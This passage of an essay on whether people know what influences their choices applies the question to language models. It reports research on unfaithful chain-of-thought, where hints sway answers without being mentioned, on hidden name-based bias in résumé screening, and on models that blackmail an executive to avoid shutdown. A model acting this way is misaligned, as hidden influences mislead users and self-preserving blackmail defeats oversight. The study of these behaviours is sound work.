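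The best evidence that people learn more than fragments comes from experiments that test them on different symbols from the ones they studied. Gerry Altmann and colleagues had people study letter strings and then judge sequences of musical tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. Remembering letter pairs doesn't help with tones, but studying the letters still improved people's judgements by about 5%, so they must have learned something about the structure. Shanks and St. John reply that it could have been something simple, such as the fact that the first two symbols are never the same, and that people might well have reported this if asked. That is possible, but they are guessing what people would have said. Fragments explain most of the success in these experiments, and the small remainder could still be unconscious knowledge.

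### The right-most stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known example by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of garments. They set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked passers-by which of four garments was the best quality. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings.

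In both studies, people chose the right-most article far more often than chance would predict. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that the four pairs of stockings drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were talking to a madman.

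The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that people were probably not responding to position, and Newell and Shanks have developed the argument. People usually examine a row of items from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed that these shoppers did. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it seems worse, the shopper will end up with the last pair, because the stockings are identical. On this account, position affected the choice only by setting the order of the comparisons. The shopper was judging quality throughout, so "quality" is an accurate report of the reason for the choice.

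In that case, the judgement of quality was the proximal cause of the choice and position was only a distal cause, like the accordion music that made a shopper think of France. A diner may order spinach because they believe it is healthy, and believe this because their mother said so years ago. Even if they have forgotten her advice, they can still explain correctly why they ordered it.

If the shoppers had followed this rule exactly, they would all have chosen the right-most pair, but 60% did not. A looser version fits better. Suppose the shopper compares each pair with the current favourite, cannot tell them apart, and picks one at random. The last pair has to be picked in only one comparison, so it ends up as the choice half the time. The third pair has to be picked in two comparisons, which happens a quarter of the time. The first and second pairs each have to be picked in three, so each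 has a one-in-eight chance. With only 52 shoppers, the actual choices are well within the range that this model would produce.

But other processes could produce a similar pattern. Nakajima and colleagues describe an earlier Japanese experiment in which people took items from shelves that each held four identical objects. The experimenters had used a pretext to put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, so that people would use the other hand.

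| Position | Stockings | Coin-toss model | Shelf, right hand | Shelf, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-most | 12% | 12.5% | 8% | 63% |
| Second | 17% | 12.5% | 8% | 17% |
| Third | 31% | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| Right-most | 40% | 50% | 62% | 7% |

If something like this had happened with the stockings, the shoppers would have been wrong to say that they chose on quality. This explanation is less natural for the stockings, because the shoppers were judging them and announcing a verdict, not just taking a stocking. Still, we cannot determine from the figures which process was at work. The bias is also inconsistent. One team found it with athletic socks only when people were short of time, and in a study of American supermarkets, shoppers favoured the middle rows of a shelf.

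A more direct test would have some shoppers start at the right-hand end. If the order of comparison drives the choice, they should favour the left-most pair. Researchers could also ask people whether they had compared the items one after another. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that Nisbett and Wilson did not ask this, and say that only a denial of having made such comparisons would point to an unconscious influence. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, the philosopher Louise Antony asks why none of the shoppers described comparing the pairs this way if that is how they chose. She suspects that they were making up reasons, because four identical pairs of stockings gave them no good reason to prefer one. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how well people explain choices they make for a reason.

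The evidence therefore supports the sequential account's claim about the order in which people looked, but not its claim about the rule they followed. The objection to Nisbett and Wilson's reading succeeds because they had not shown that "quality" was a false account of the choice, though it doesn't establish that the account was true.

### Whether the shoppers should have known about position

Newell and Shanks argue that, if the sequential account is right, the shoppers were also correct to deny that position had any effect. In their view, saying that position influenced these shoppers unconsciously is like saying that someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

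This seems too generous. If the sequential account is right, moving a pair of stockings from the right-hand end to the left would have made people less likely to choose it. Position therefore influenced the choice, and a shopper who sincerely denied this was unaware of the influence. The same is true of the apartment hunter if she would have taken whichever apartment she saw last. She may have excellent reasons for liking it, but she would probably want to know this before signing a lease.

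The layout of the stockings also differs from the mother's advice about spinach because the shoppers could see it the whole time. They didn't need to remember anything from years ago, and could have asked themselves whether they would have felt the same about a pair at the other end. This does not make position one of their reasons, and someone asked only "Why did you choose these?" has no particular duty to mention it, but it is fair to ask about it directly. Their answers are evidence that they did not know position mattered, though not that they were mistaken about judging quality.

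A distal cause can also matter more than the proximal one. Irene Blair and colleagues found in 2004 that prison inmates with more Afrocentric facial features, such as darker skin and fuller lips, had received harsher sentences, and suggested that judges were unaware of this form of stereotyping. Newell and Shanks reply that judges may have associated such features with hostility or low intelligence, and may have consciously sentenced people more harshly for seeming hostile. In that case, a judge who said "he seemed hostile" would have given an accurate reason, but might not have known that the defendant's facial features had created that impression. Anyone trying to make sentencing fairer would need to know about the effect of those features.

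### How a hint can work through a model's reasoning

The same question arises when a hint changes a language model's answer but the model's chain of thought never mentions the hint. The model may have settled on the hinted answer and then written an argument for it that is unrelated to the hint. Or the hint may have affected which facts the model recalled and which doubts it pursued, and these may have led it to the answer. In the second case, the written reasons would be proximal causes of the answer and the hint would be a distal cause.

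In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked for the influence in the reasoning itself. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model answered each version of each question 100 times. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each of these, they found a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

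They then took the first sentence of each chain of thought, pasted it in after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end. The model never saw the professor's opinion in these runs, so any extra tendency to answer B had to come from the sentences. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier post by members of the team, gives the example of a 30-sentence chain of thought. The model might choose the hinted answer 10% of the time with none of the sentences and 30% of the time with the first eight.

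Across the 40 questions, the hinted answer became more common as the researchers added sentences, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint had many small effects that added up, and they call the result "nudged reasoning". The hint also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which models of this kind often write before checking a step, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

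The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had picked chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer. Any argument that ends in B is likely to make B look better as it goes along, whether or not a hint prompted it. The model might have produced some of these arguments without the hint. For example, if a hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 40%, the model would have given about three-quarters of those answers anyway. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence that the hint affected the reasoning. So is the earlier post's finding that the sentences that did most to promote the hinted answer tended to be ones the hint had made more probable.

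### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

These results suggest that the sentences helped produce the answer, since they could lead the model to it even after the researchers removed the hint. To that extent, the model reported its proximal reasons correctly. But the report may be incomplete, because in the original run the hint was still in the prompt when the model wrote its final answer and could have affected that step directly. The hint is also less remote than a mother's advice about spinach, because the model could draw on it while writing each sentence.

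Other researchers think that models often choose an answer first and then construct an argument for it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible-looking argument each time. Macar and colleagues grant that hinted reasoning is partly like this, but they think it is better described as genuine reasoning with a bias. One of their arguments is that, more than 80% of the time, hints don't change the answer.

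The transplant experiment cannot settle this disagreement. A model could choose its answer at the outset and then write an argument to justify it, and that argument could still gradually persuade a copy of the model that had never seen the hint, just as a lawyer who knew from the start which side to take can gradually win over a jury. To find out when the original model chose its answer, researchers would have to restart its reasoning from various points, with the hint still in place, and see how early it stopped giving other answers.

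Stated reasons can also have little effect. In another part of *Thought Branches*, four models played an email assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the runs that ended in blackmail, the models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers removed each such sentence and let the model continue, intervening again if the same idea came back. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove for good, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or any other response. Sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive, since it could operate without appearing in the text. But a reader who took those sentences as the explanation for the blackmail would probably give them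 too much weight.

### How accurate reasons can still mislead

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models often leave out a hint because mentioning it would not help them solve the problem. A chain of thought helps a model work out intermediate steps and recall facts, and writing "a professor thinks it's B" does neither. If that is right, the omission is poor evidence that the model could not have reported the hint's effect. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that human explanations also leave out many influences, and that nobody expects a complete list. This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a fault, though some omissions may still be harmful.

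Suppose a user tells a model that they think the answer is B, and the model replies with a sensible argument for B that does not mention the user's opinion. The user may take this as independent support, even though the model's answer was partly based on their opinion. Even if every reason in the argument also contributed to the answer, the user would still be more confident than they should be.

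Checking the argument may not help much, because a biased selection of plausible points need not contain any obviously false step. In informal tests, members of the team showed hinted chains of thought to other models and asked them to find the flaw. Weaker models found none. Even leading models of the time often accepted the reasoning, although they could easily answer the question on its own.

The same difficulty arises when a model screens job applicants. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés and changed only the name on each to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each version of each résumé and restarted the model at every sentence to measure how that sentence affected the decision.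 For example, a remark that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by about 6 percentage points.

Some kinds of sentence appeared more often with a Black woman's name and others with a white man's, and these differences correlated weakly (0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision. In a statistical model, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average. The result was significant for only five of the eight résumés, so the exact figure is uncertain. But it suggests that much of the bias worked through reasons that look legitimate, such as whether a candidate was too senior for the job. An employer who read one evaluation could learn what had counted against the candidate and still not know that the name had made a difference. To find that out, the employer would have to run the same résumé many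 times under another name.

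## Making the test sensitive enough to find the knowledge

Even a question about the right factor can fail to bring out what someone knows. People asked "Why did you choose that?" have to search their memory unaided, decide which thoughts are worth mentioning, and put them into words. Someone who had noticed a pattern but wasn't sure of it might say nothing. Shanks and St. John therefore set a sensitivity criterion alongside the information criterion. Before concluding that people are unaware of something, a researcher must show that the test can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

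It is hard to prove that a test catches everything a person knows, since nobody has an independent list of that knowledge. Shanks and St. John think it is more practical to make the awareness test at least as sensitive as the task that revealed the influence. To do this, the researcher keeps the same cues and changes only the instructions. Lewicki's participants, for example, had learned about the digit 6 while quickly pressing buttons in response to a divided screen. Asking them to describe the pattern removed most of those cues. They might have revealed more if they had stayed at the screen and been asked to press the button for the quadrant where they expected the next digit. Similarly, people who could not state the rules of an artificial grammar were good at recognising the letter pairs they had seen.

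Asking during the task gives people the best chance of remembering, but it can also change what they know. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues, people saw pairs of stimuli, and a later recognition test suggested that they were aware of 18% of the pairings. When the researchers also questioned people during the learning stage, the figure was 77%. The questions had evidently drawn people's attention to the pairings.

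### The Iowa Gambling Task

The best-known dispute about sensitivity concerns a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced in 1994. Players receive $2,000 in play money and draw cards one at a time from any of four decks. They win money on every card and also lose money on some. The game ends after 100 cards, but nobody tells the players this.

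| | Two "bad" decks | Two "good" decks |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Within each pair, one deck has frequent small losses and the other has rare large ones. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before it costs the player $1,250.

In 1997, Bechara's team stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask players two open questions: what they had worked out about the game and how they felt about it. On average, players said they had no idea until about the 50th card. They then had a hunch, meaning they liked the good decks but said they were guessing. By about the 80th card, most could confidently explain which decks were good.

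The team also measured small changes in sweating from the skin's electrical conductance. They reported that players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat more before drawing from a bad one, while they still had no idea what was going on. They took the sweating as a sign of "somatic markers", emotional signals that can guide people towards good choices before they know which ones are good.

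Newell and Shanks point out that the early preference for the good decks was not statistically significant. Two later teams asked the same questions and found no such preference among players who had not yet reached a hunch. So there may have been no early influence for players to be unaware of. Even if there was, the players may have known more than those two open questions revealed.

### A more detailed questionnaire

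Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students the original questions and another 20 a much more detailed set. The second group rated each deck, explained the ratings, and said which deck they would choose if they had to stick to one for the rest of the game. They also estimated what they would win or lose overall from ten more cards.

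Finally, they estimated each deck's win per card, its number of losses in ten cards, and the size of its average loss. From these answers, Maia and McClelland could work out what a player ought to expect from each card:

expected result = win per card − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

If a player remembered exactly the wins and losses from the deck with the rare $1,250 loss, their answers would work out to 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250, or −$25. The player wouldn't have to do this calculation to show they knew enough to avoid the deck.

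Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, defining the two best decks by each player's own results so far. The bad decks look best at first because their losses come late, so a player who has drawn several $100 cards without a loss has good reason to continue.

At the 20th card, 80% of the players gave their highest rating to one of their two best decks, and 85% said they would stick with one of them. Players who were asked the original open questions did not seem to reach a hunch until about the 50th card. The percentages overstate how many players knew, because two of the four decks counted as right and a guess would be right half the time. If everyone who didn't know picked at random, about 60% knew by the first measure and about 70% by the second, which is still a majority.

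Throughout the game, players named a good deck when questioned more often than they drew from one, perhaps because some were still exploring. Nearly everyone who drew from a good deck could also say that it was good. The few exceptions were a player who seemed to choose at random and a couple of early cases that could have been luck. Another player chose well in three rounds although her numerical estimates favored the wrong decks, but her explanation in her own words showed that she knew enough to make those choices. Open questions can therefore also reveal knowledge that specific questions don't, so a careful researcher would ask both kinds.

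The detailed questions do not seem to have taught players the game. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they drew from the good decks, and the first round of questions came at the 20th card, so no earlier round could have helped players answer it. But some players may not have compared the decks until asked, and may have worked out their estimates on the spot from the cards they remembered. Maia and McClelland acknowledge this, and also say that the knowledge players reported need not have caused their choices. They conclude that how well people played can be explained without unconscious signals, which is a weaker claim than that people knew why they chose each card.

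In three further experiments by other researchers, players also rated the good decks more highly before they began to favour them in play.

### The reply from Iowa

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, accepted that most players had considerable knowledge of the game, and said that this result undermined the traditional method of simply asking people what they know. But they denied that it damaged their theory, which concerns emotional signals that may be conscious or unconscious. Their main evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. Some of these patients could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, without the usual rise in sweating beforehand.

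This defends the idea that emotion helps people act on what they know, but not the more famous claim from 1997 that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does". The timing of the sweating doesn't support that claim much either. One team found that sweating began to differ between bad and good decks at about the 80th card, long after players had started choosing well, and another found this at about the 30th. Most players could already identify a good deck before either point.

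The patients still show that someone can report a fact correctly without acting on it. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients had trouble giving up the bad decks because those decks pay so well at the start. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards to remove the early advantage, and the patients then played about as well as other people.

### Betting as a test of awareness

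People may keep quiet about a suspicion because they aren't sure of it, so some researchers have asked them to bet on their decisions instead. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) explains that the method assumes people will bet high when they are aware that a decision is correct. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *Betting on Consciousness*, welcomed the idea because people can bet without examining their own consciousness, and examining it might disturb what a researcher wants to measure.

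In a 2007 study, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had people play a version of the Iowa game in which they bet £10 or £20 on every card. The players began to favour the good decks at around the 40th card but did not reliably bet more on them until around the 70th. Persaud and colleagues concluded that unconscious knowledge had guided the choices in between. Newell and Shanks find this implausible, because players in other studies could identify the good decks by the 20th card. They think the bets either were not sensitive enough to detect awareness or measured something else.

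One likely reason is the fear of losing. Suppose someone thinks they have a 60% chance of being right and can bet either £1 or £2. On average, the £2 bet would gain them 40p (0.6 × £2 − 0.4 × £2) and the £1 bet would gain them 20p, so they should bet £2. But suppose that losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good. Counting losses double, the £2 bet is worth −40p to them (0.6 × £2 − 0.4 × £4) and the £1 bet is worth −20p, so they will bet £1 even though they believe they are probably right.

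In Fleming and Dolan's (2010) *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, thirteen people decided whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum on their answer. The larger sum was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. As the larger sum increased, people bet it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at telling words from non-words. A researcher who relied on the bets would have wrongly concluded that raising the stakes made people less aware of what they saw.

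*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared bets with plain statements of confidence. Seventy students did an artificial-grammar task like Reber's. After judging each new string, 40 of them bet one or two sweets, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups got about two-thirds of the answers right, but the students who bet chose the low bet 63% of the time, while the others said they were guessing only 46% of the time. Among the students who bet, those who disliked risk also appeared less aware. There was no such relationship among the students who stated their confidence.

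Dislike of risk may not account for the whole gap between choices and bets. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* reports an experiment with the Iowa game in which each player's risk aversion, measured separately, explained only part of this gap. But Newell and Shanks cite an experiment in which bets matched choices very closely once players had no reason to fear a loss. These results are hard to reconcile, but a low bet is weak evidence that someone doesn't know they are right.

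### When a test is too sensitive

Each of these improvements makes it easier for people to show what they know. But the psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle warned in 1988 that unconscious knowledge may also raise people's scores on an awareness test. If so, a good score doesn't prove awareness.

This is a problem for part of Maia and McClelland's questionnaire. If an unconscious feeling draws a player to one deck, they will name that deck when asked which one they would stick with for the rest of the game, because answering is just another choice between decks. The same feeling could lead them to give it the highest rating. It is harder to see how a player could work out from a vague liking how often a deck loses money and how much, so the numerical estimates are better evidence of conscious knowledge. But the feeling could affect these estimates too, since a player who likes a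 deck may guess that it pays well.

Making a test more sensitive therefore reduces the risk of missing conscious knowledge but increases the risk of counting unconscious knowledge as conscious.

To avoid needing a perfect test, Reingold and Merikle proposed giving people two tests that differ only in their instructions. The researcher asks for the information in the direct test but doesn't mention it in the indirect one. People who consciously know something should do at least as well when told to use it as when nobody mentions it. If they do better on the indirect test, something other than conscious knowledge is probably helping them.

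An experiment on surgical patients came close to this design. In 1990, John Kihlstrom and colleagues played pairs of related words to patients under general anaesthetic, about 67 times each. Afterwards, the patients showed no sign of remembering the pairs when they were given one word and asked to recall its partner. But when they were asked for the first thing that a word brought to mind, they produced its partner more often than they did for pairs they had not heard. Another team followed the same procedure with a different anaesthetic and did not find the effect, so the result is suggestive at best.

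### Being right and knowing that one is right

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what a test of awareness should measure. Objective measures test whether people can tell things apart, such as a legal string of letters from an illegal one, while subjective measures test whether people think they know the answer.

A second experiment by Dienes and Seth shows how the two can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Thirty students judged letter strings as before. After each judgement, they shuffled two cards, one of which would win a sweet, and picked one. They then bet on either their judgement or the card, winning a sweet if they were right and losing nothing if they were wrong. If they thought the choice made no difference, they were to bet on the card.

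| What the student bet on | Share of judgements | Judgements that were correct | Conclusion from an objective measure | Conclusion from a subjective measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own judgement | 72% | 75% | Aware | Aware |
| The card | 28% | 58% | Aware | Unaware |

Students would have got half the judgements right by guessing. In the second row, they treated their judgements as no better than the draw of a card, yet 58% were right. Dienes and Seth take this as evidence of unconscious knowledge, because it meets what Dienes and others call the guessing criterion. The 17-point gap between the rows shows that the students also had some conscious knowledge, because they could partly tell when they were right. Someone who treats any score above chance as awareness would instead say that the students were aware in both rows.

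Subjective measures have their own weakness, because people differ in how sure they have to be before they stop calling an answer a guess. Betting against a card reduces this problem because everyone can see what a fifty-fifty chance looks like. A subjective measure is still the better guide to whether someone knew of an influence, since a person can pick the right answer because of something they don't know is affecting them.

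But people can be confident in an answer without knowing what led them to it. Dienes and Seth separate knowing that a string is legal from knowing what makes it legal. A student might bet on a string because it feels right, without knowing that its familiar letter pairs produced the feeling. A player could be certain that one deck is best without knowing which past wins and losses made it seem so. To find out whether people know what influenced them, a researcher has to ask about the influence as well as their confidence.

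### Giving a model more than one chance to mention a hint

In most hint experiments, researchers read one chain of thought per question and never ask the model about the hint. This test is even less sensitive than asking "Why did you choose that?" Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that many of the omissions found this way come from incomplete explanations rather than false ones.

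They began by running the usual test on three small models, with hints towards an answer the model had not chosen. The hints came in three forms:

- Professor: a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, B.
- Metadata: the suggested answer, placed in a block of XML, a format for labelling data.
- Black squares: marks beside the right answers in some worked examples, and beside the suggested answer in the question itself.

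The models always wrote the most probable next word, so each version of a question had a single answer. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought failed to acknowledge the hint about 80% of the time or more, and close to 100% of the time for the metadata and black-squares hints. Two larger models omitted the professor hint less often on one set of questions, in as few as 65% of cases.

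Some of these omissions occurred because the model wrote no reasoning at all, which left out every influence on its answer, not just the hint. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer without acknowledging the metadata hint on 1,123 questions from one set, but only 109 of its chains of thought were usable in a follow-up test. Most of the rest were empty or contained only an end-of-text marker.

To see whether models could mention the hints if they had more chances, Zaman and Srivastava ran each hinted question 128 times, this time with some randomness in the choice of words. They kept the runs that ended in the hinted answer. If there are *n* of these, and *c* of them acknowledge the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs acknowledges it is:

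faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that every chosen run is silent. The researchers average the result over the questions with at least 32 usable runs.

Suppose that 64 runs give the hinted answer and four of them acknowledge the hint. With *k* = 1, the score is 4 ÷ 64, or about 6%. With *k* = 16, it is 1 − C(60, 16) ÷ C(64, 16), or about 69%. The score rises because the researcher now gives the model credit if at least one of sixteen runs acknowledges the hint, even though the proportion of runs that do so is unchanged.

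With the hint giving a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it's score rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 runs, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra runs made little difference to any of the three small models with the metadata and black-squares hints. The larger Qwen3-32B improved with all three kinds of hint, and most with the professor's opinion.

### Whether the rise shows hidden knowledge

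Zaman and Srivastava consider two explanations for the rise. The hint may shape the reasoning in every run, though the model mentions this only sometimes. Or the model may only occasionally give a faithful account, which a researcher will eventually find by taking many samples. They concede that the score cannot distinguish these explanations for a single question, but they think the overall pattern favours the first because the score rises steadily with more runs, and only for some hints.

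Neither point is convincing. The score can never fall as *k* grows, whatever the reason for the mentions, because a larger group of runs is always at least as likely to include a mention. The contrast between hints could come from different rates of mention. In the original single runs, gemma-3-4b-it acknowledged the professor hint in about 18% of the cases where it changed the answer, and the metadata hint in about 0.5%. If each run independently had those chances of a mention, the chance of at least one in 16 runs would be about 96% for the professor hint and 8% for the metadata hint. The professor hint's curve would rise steeply and the metadata hint's would look almost flat, even if the model was unaware of the hint in every silent run.

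Zaman and Srivastava also suggest in their abstract that tight length limits explain many of the omissions. Taking more samples does not test this, because it does not make each chain of thought longer. The researchers chose not to test longer chains because models may stop early anyway, and forcing them to continue could produce unnatural text.

Labelling errors are another difficulty. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, labelled each chain of thought by whether it acknowledged the hint. When the researchers checked 100 of these labels by hand, 80 were correct. But only five of the 14 chains it labelled as acknowledging the hint did so, and it missed 11 others that did. It wrongly flagged nine of the 84 chains that contained no acknowledgement, or about 11%.

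An 11% error rate matters much more when one success in sixteen runs is enough. If such errors were independent, the judge would find at least one false acknowledgement in 16 silent runs about 85% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁶). It can't have made mistakes this often with the metadata and black-squares hints, or their scores would have risen too. But a model may discuss a professor's opinion without relying on it, which makes the professor hint easier to misjudge. The judge also misses some real acknowledgements, which lowers the score, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.9. In the same check, GPT-4o found only about one false acknowledgement, so a stronger judge could remove much of this doubt.

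Even with a perfect judge, it would be unclear what one mention in sixteen runs shows about the other fifteen. The mention is some evidence about them, because the same model had the same hint in its prompt and reached the same answer every time. It shows that the model can recognise the hint as a reason for its answer and say so. A run without a mention therefore does not show that the model cannot.

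But each run is a separate piece of reasoning, so a mention in one run is good evidence that the model can recognize the hint's influence, but weak evidence that it did so in any particular silent run. Imagine a shopper who could live through the same visit to the wine aisle sixteen times. On one visit the shopper thinks, "This accordion is putting me in the mood for something French," and on the other fifteen the thought never occurs, though the shopper was capable of it every time. A model could likewise weigh the professor's opinion openly in one run and be influenced by the hint in the others without registering the influence.

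### Reasoning that carries the influence of a hint

Zaman and Srivastava think that hints shape the reasoning even when the chain of thought doesn't mention them, and that a different experiment supports this view. They took chains that did not mention the hint and used causal mediation analysis to divide the hint's influence into a direct part and a part that passes through the chain of thought.

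To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question, kept the chain of thought the model had written without the hint, and recorded how much the hinted answer's probability rose. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question and swapped in the chain of thought the model had written with the hint. Suppose the hinted answer's probability starts at 10%. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, and swapping only the chain of thought raises it to 45%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35.

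With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and smaller with the black squares. In the larger Qwen3-32B, however, the written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely with the metadata hint, so that hint must have affected the answer in some other way.

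A model's reasoning can reflect a hint without mentioning it. In one example, a model was asked whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. It first answered no, writing that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin. After a hint that a professor thought the answer was yes, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along.

Like the transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues, these results suggest that the written reasons often help to produce the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that the model knew where those reasons came from. A better test of what the model knew would be to ask about the hint after a run in which the model didn't mention it.

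## Knowledge that is forgotten or withheld

People may know about an influence while they are choosing and forget it before anyone asks, or they may remember it and prefer not to say. Either way, the interviewer hears the same answer as if they had never known.

Newell and Shanks's immediacy criterion guards against forgetting by requiring researchers to question people during a choice or soon after it. Their reliability criterion guards against withholding by requiring that a person's report not be affected by things that didn't affect the choice. For example, a wish to look sensible may not affect which bottle a shopper picks up but may still change what the shopper tells a researcher.

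Researchers can tell forgetting from withholding by varying how soon they ask people about an influence and how much people risk by admitting it. Asking sooner should increase reports from people who forget, and lowering the risk should increase reports from people who are withholding, however long the delay.

### Forgetting between choice and interview

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon published an influential account of such forgetting in 1980, partly in answer to Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people can easily report a thought while they are attending to it. Some thoughts pass into longer-term memory, where the right cue can bring them back, and the rest are soon forgotten. Right after a ten-second task, a person can still recall most of what they thought. Much later they remember less, and a question such as "Why did you do that?" encourages them to infer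 what they must have been thinking.

On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's subjects may have relied on ready-made theories because the experimenters asked too late, and asked about causes instead of thoughts. Forgetting could explain only part of the detergent result, though. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, so they had not forgotten the cue. They might have forgotten briefly thinking of the sea just before they said "Tide".

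It is hard to check whether someone had a thought and later forgot it. The obvious way is to question people during the task as well as afterwards. Baeyens and colleagues found far more awareness when they did this. Forgetting could explain the difference, but the questions could also have caused it by drawing attention to the pairings.

### When asking changes the decision

In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, a commentary on Newell and Shanks's article, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) object to the immediacy criterion because repeatedly asking people about their choices may change how they choose. Someone who would otherwise have gone by feel may start choosing deliberately, and the researcher would then find conscious knowledge that the questions had helped to create.

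Newell and Shanks cited a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and colleagues, in which questions about awareness during the task did not affect how well people did. McLaren and colleagues reply that this is a null result, a kind of evidence Newell and Shanks distrust when others use it to argue for unconscious processes. They add that two groups can do equally well using different methods. The same reply could be made to Maia and McClelland's finding that their detailed questions did not change how often players drew from the good decks.

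Ericsson and Simon thought that saying one's thoughts aloud slows a person down but leaves the thoughts largely unchanged, while having to explain them can change them. If they are right, a researcher would interfere less with card players' thinking by asking them to think aloud than by asking them to justify each draw.

Questions during a task do not always make people conscious of what they are doing. In an earlier study, some of McLaren's co-authors used a modified version of the Iowa game with an awareness test as strict as Maia and McClelland's. Players learned to make good choices before they could explain how. McLaren and colleagues concede that the study had low statistical power.

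Their best evidence comes from experiments that measured the pattern of people's choices as well as their accuracy. Participants sorted green squares by pressing one of two keys. The right key depended on a square's brightness, or on its hue in a later experiment, but participants weren't told this and had to learn from feedback. Then, without feedback, they sorted squares that varied much more widely.

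Participants who could name the relevant feature did steadily better as the squares became more extreme, as people following a rule such as "left for bright" would. Those who could not name it did best with squares slightly more extreme than the ones they had trained on, and worse with squares more extreme than that. Pigeons show the same pattern, which psychologists call peak shift.

McLaren and colleagues admit that their awareness test would fail the sensitivity criterion. The result is still useful evidence against withholding, because people who knew the rule and kept quiet about it should have sorted the squares like the people who stated it. Those who did not state the rule may still have had a vaguer idea that they did not think worth reporting. Researchers could use the same method to test whether asking questions during a task interferes with it. If it does, people who are questioned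 during the task should show the rule-following pattern more often, even if their overall scores are no higher.

### Funnelled debriefing

Priming researchers can hardly ask about the prime during the experiment, since a question about old age would give away the point of the words. They often wait until the end and then use a funnelled debriefing, an interview that begins with broad questions and becomes more specific. For an experiment like the one on walking speed, the questions might be:

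- What do you think the study was about?
- Did the language test seem connected with anything else you did?
- Did you notice anything about the words in the test?
- Could words about old age have affected how you walked?

The broad questions come first because they do not suggest an answer, and the specific ones follow to prompt people's memory. Researchers commonly exclude anyone who identifies the connection.

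The answers become harder to interpret as the questions become more specific. Someone who brings up old age at the first question probably had it in mind already, but someone who agrees only at the last one may be remembering it or may have just worked it out from the question. The interview also does poorly on immediacy because it takes place some time after the behaviour. And a researcher who hopes to show an unconscious influence has little incentive to press people, because every participant who reports the connection weakens the case.

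Participants have reasons not to say that they guessed the purpose of an experiment. Many realise that having guessed it may make their results useless, and they may not want to spoil the researcher's work or waste the hour they have just spent.

### Participants who knew and did not say

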